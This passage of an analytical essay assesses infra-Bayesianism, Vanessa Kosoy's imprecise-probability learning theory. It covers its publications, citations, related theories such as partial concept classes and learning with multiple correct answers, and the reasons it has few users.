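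The theory has since reached academic venues. The paper on imprecise bandits grew out of Kosoy's master's thesis, which the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz supervised. Kosoy submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in November 2024, and the journal published it in July 2025. The Conference on Learning Theory accepted Appel and Kosoy's paper in 2025 and Kosoy's paper on ambiguous online learning in 2026. Referees at these venues don't have to care about alignment, so their acceptance is fairly good evidence that the theorems are sound and interest learning theorists.

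Kosoy and Pathak work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) in Delaware, and Kosoy is also at the Technion in Haifa. In their October 2026 paper, they acknowledge funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco.

The clearest case of other people building on the theory is the working agent by Aryal and colleagues, whose paper was accepted by a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is among the paper's fifteen authors. But the fifteen met through SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, so this is growth within the alignment community.

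### Citations and credit

A citation count would be a poor measure of the framework's following. Six of the 81 works that Kosoy and Pathak cite are by Kosoy, alone or with Appel. None of the four main papers from 2025 and 2026 has "infra-Bayesian" in its title, so a researcher could use robust bandits without coming across the term. The entry on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, is a few sentences long and was last revised in May 2023.

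Citations by other researchers also vary in how much they rely on the theory. Aryal and colleagues depend on it throughout. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions Appel and Kosoy's work in one sentence, as a recent use of imprecise probability in reinforcement learning. Both papers give AI safety or alignment as a motivation, so neither is a clear example of use outside alignment research.

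Wyeth and Hutter arrive at credal sets by reinterpreting the missing probability in AIXI. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI considers programs that may stop producing output, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1 and 0.3 to its being 0. The missing 0.2 can be read as the chance that the sequence ends there, which for an agent would mean death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is as natural to treat it as ignorance. The probability of a 1 could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and this range defines a credal set.

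If a 1 earns the agent a point, the worst-case value is 0.5. AIXI's usual formula gives the same answer because it counts the missing 0.2 as worth nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two always agree for total discounted reward if rewards are never negative, so AIXI was already using a worst-case rule for one part of its uncertainty. They also find that the credal interpretation can make the agent's values somewhat easier to approximate by computer. They cite Walley's 1991 book for the idea of using imprecise probability when no hypothesis is true, which shows that researchers can use the central idea of infra-Bayesianism and properly credit someone else.

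### Similar theories from elsewhere

Other learning theorists have allowed hypotheses to leave things out. In 2022, Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran published a theory of partial concept classes, in which hypotheses can be undefined on some inputs. For example, the hypothesis that a straight line separates two kinds of points with a wide gap between them can be undefined inside the gap, because no point will fall there if the hypothesis is true.

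Kosoy treats this as a simple special case of ambiguous online learning, in which an undefined input has an empty set of permitted labels. The infra-Bayesian examples usually leave something open because anything might happen, so they permit every label instead. Still, the two theories are close enough that Kosoy used a complexity measure from the first to prove her √N bound on mistakes.

Ambiguous online learning is also close to an older problem called apple tasting, in which the learner labels each item 0 or 1 but gets feedback only when it answers 1, just as people learn whether an apple is good only by biting it. Kosoy showed how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same worst-case number of mistakes, which explains why both problems have the same three cases.

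The nearest parallel is *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) at the University of Waterloo. They start from language generation, where many but not all completions of a prompt are acceptable. Each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable answers to every question, and the learner has to produce one of them. They cite none of Kosoy's work, so they seem to have reached set-valued hypotheses independently.

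Their learner has to give only one acceptable label, which is easier than Kosoy's task. Kosoy's learner must give a set of labels that includes the one that then occurs and none that the true hypothesis excludes. In the earlier example, each hypothesis fixes the label of one number at 1 and allows either label for every other number. Their learner can always answer 1 and never be wrong. In Kosoy's task, if there are 1,000 numbers and a hypothesis for each, an adversary can force 999 mistakes from any deterministic learner. In the easier task, the best learner makes at most nine mistakes on any class of 1,000 hypotheses, provided one of them is true.

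Pour and colleagues also study the case Kosoy set aside, in which no hypothesis has to be true. One of their examples has one question and three possible answers. Under each of the three hypotheses, a different pair of answers is acceptable. After each round, the learner sees one acceptable answer but doesn't find out whether its own answer was acceptable.

An adversary can exploit this by revealing an answer at random each round. The learner must give at least one of the three answers a third or more of the time. Suppose it is 1. When the adversary reveals 2 or 3, it makes both of them acceptable, and when it reveals 1, only 1 is acceptable. The first hypothesis is then exactly right in two rounds out of three. A learner that answers 1 a third of the time is wrong in four rounds out of nine, and answering 1 more often makes this worse. Over 9,000 rounds, the learner makes at least 1,000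 more mistakes on average than the hypothesis. It can't tell which answer the adversary has targeted, because the revealed answers would look just as random if the target were 2 or 3.

A learner that sees the whole acceptable set after each round does far better, with expected regret in this example of at most about 1.6 mistakes, however long the game lasts. If the learner sees one acceptable answer and also learns whether its own was acceptable, regret grows no faster than roughly √T.

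This result bears on whether infra-Bayesianism could do without a true hypothesis. A learner that gets too little feedback may be unable to benefit from a set-valued hypothesis that is right most of the time, so some of the missing theorems about false but useful partial hypotheses may be impossible to prove for certain kinds of feedback. The outlook is better for robust bandits, where the learner always knows its reward, which is more like finding out whether its own answer was acceptable.

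Credal sets have spread through machine learning independently of infra-Bayesianism. The work on neural networks and statistical learning described earlier draws on the older theory of imprecise probability. Aryal and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Edalat and others on how credal sets can be refined and converge.

### Why so few people use it

The founding posts are hard to read. Matolcsi had trouble with their "imposing wall of mathematical formulas" and warned newcomers against spending months on the details. The later papers are much easier to follow. Kosoy and Pathak describe the whole robust bandit game in four steps, using only credal sets. A reader who asked for a gentler explanation of Appel and Kosoy's results was told that the first 13 pages of the paper explain all of them and the rest is proofs.

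There are now easier introductions too. Gelb published hers in 2025, and in July 2026 David Dalrymple posted a "tiny introduction" to imprecise beliefs on the Alignment Forum. Kosoy and Pathak recommend Dalrymple's for examples where single probabilities aren't enough. If notation was the main obstacle, interest should grow as people read these introductions, but it is too early to tell.

A second explanation is that for years there was little to use. Matolcsi had assumed from the problem statements that the theory already solved many of the problems it set out to solve. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but very rarely a good property that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. He added that this was a lot for only two people to have achieved in a few years. He also thought Kosoy would agree that there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would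 be especially fruitful. The shortage of results explains the small following in 2023 well. It explains less now that general regret bounds and a fast algorithm exist, although other researchers have had only two months to work with the algorithm.

Engineers still have almost no infra-Bayesian software to work with. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent, which came six years after the founding posts, as the first proof-of-concept implementation. Their published code handles only problems without states, so anyone building an infra-Bayesian household robot would have to write most of the software from scratch.

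Better software might not attract many users, because older methods already solve many of the same problems. Aryal and colleagues trace robust Markov decision processes to two papers from 2005, and Exp3 can handle any robust bandit with few arms. The older methods don't suit Kosoy's traffic-light and medicine-dose examples well, but those are illustrations, not real applications. This explanation is the most damaging to the theory's prospects, because even people who understood infra-Bayesianism perfectly might have no use for it.

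The theory's aims may also put people off. Kosoy and Pathak begin their paper with the danger of an artificial superintelligence whose goals conflict with people's, an unusual motivation for work on bandits. Learning theorists can ignore the motivation and use the theorems, but alignment researchers have to decide whether a theory of ideal agents will be useful for understanding real AI systems.

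Matolcsi uses chess to explain the hope that theorems about an ideal learner can help predict a powerful AI system. The minimax algorithm would take far too long to run because it considers every possible continuation of a game, but it is simple enough to prove things about. Strong players, human or machine, approximate it, so a theorem about minimax can help predict how they will respond to an opening.

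He doubts that real systems will be close enough to the ideal by the time they become dangerous. He argues that a better mathematical theory of rational choice would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements. As he understands Kosoy's plan, people might instead build AI on principles they understand, or develop the mathematics of deep learning until its connection to ideal agents becomes clear. He is sceptical of both. If he is right, alignment researchers have good reason to work on something else, even if every infra-Bayesian theorem is correct.

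### How much a small following proves

Given these explanations, we would expect few users even if the theory were sound. Suppose a theory with this history would have so small a following 95% of the time if it were seriously flawed, and 85% of the time if it weren't. If we started with a 50% probability of a serious flaw, learning how few people use the theory should raise it only to about 53%.

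The small following is stronger evidence about usefulness. If infra-Bayesianism had made an important practical problem much easier, somebody outside alignment research would probably have used it despite the notation. The lack of such a user after six years is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because most of the results an outsider could apply are less than two years old. The evidence will be stronger if nobody has used those results by 2030.

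The framework has few users, so few people check the work. Referees have examined the papers in the journal and at the learning theory conferences, but only a handful of experts have read the founding posts. Results that appear only in those posts therefore deserve less trust than the published regret bounds.

The parallel work favours the basic idea. Pour and colleagues wanted a theory of questions with several right answers, Wyeth and Hutter wanted to give AIXI more general goals, and both ended up using sets where earlier theories used a single label or distribution. Their work doesn't support the more distinctive parts of infra-Bayesianism, such as its update rule and its treatment of predictors, because neither group needed them.
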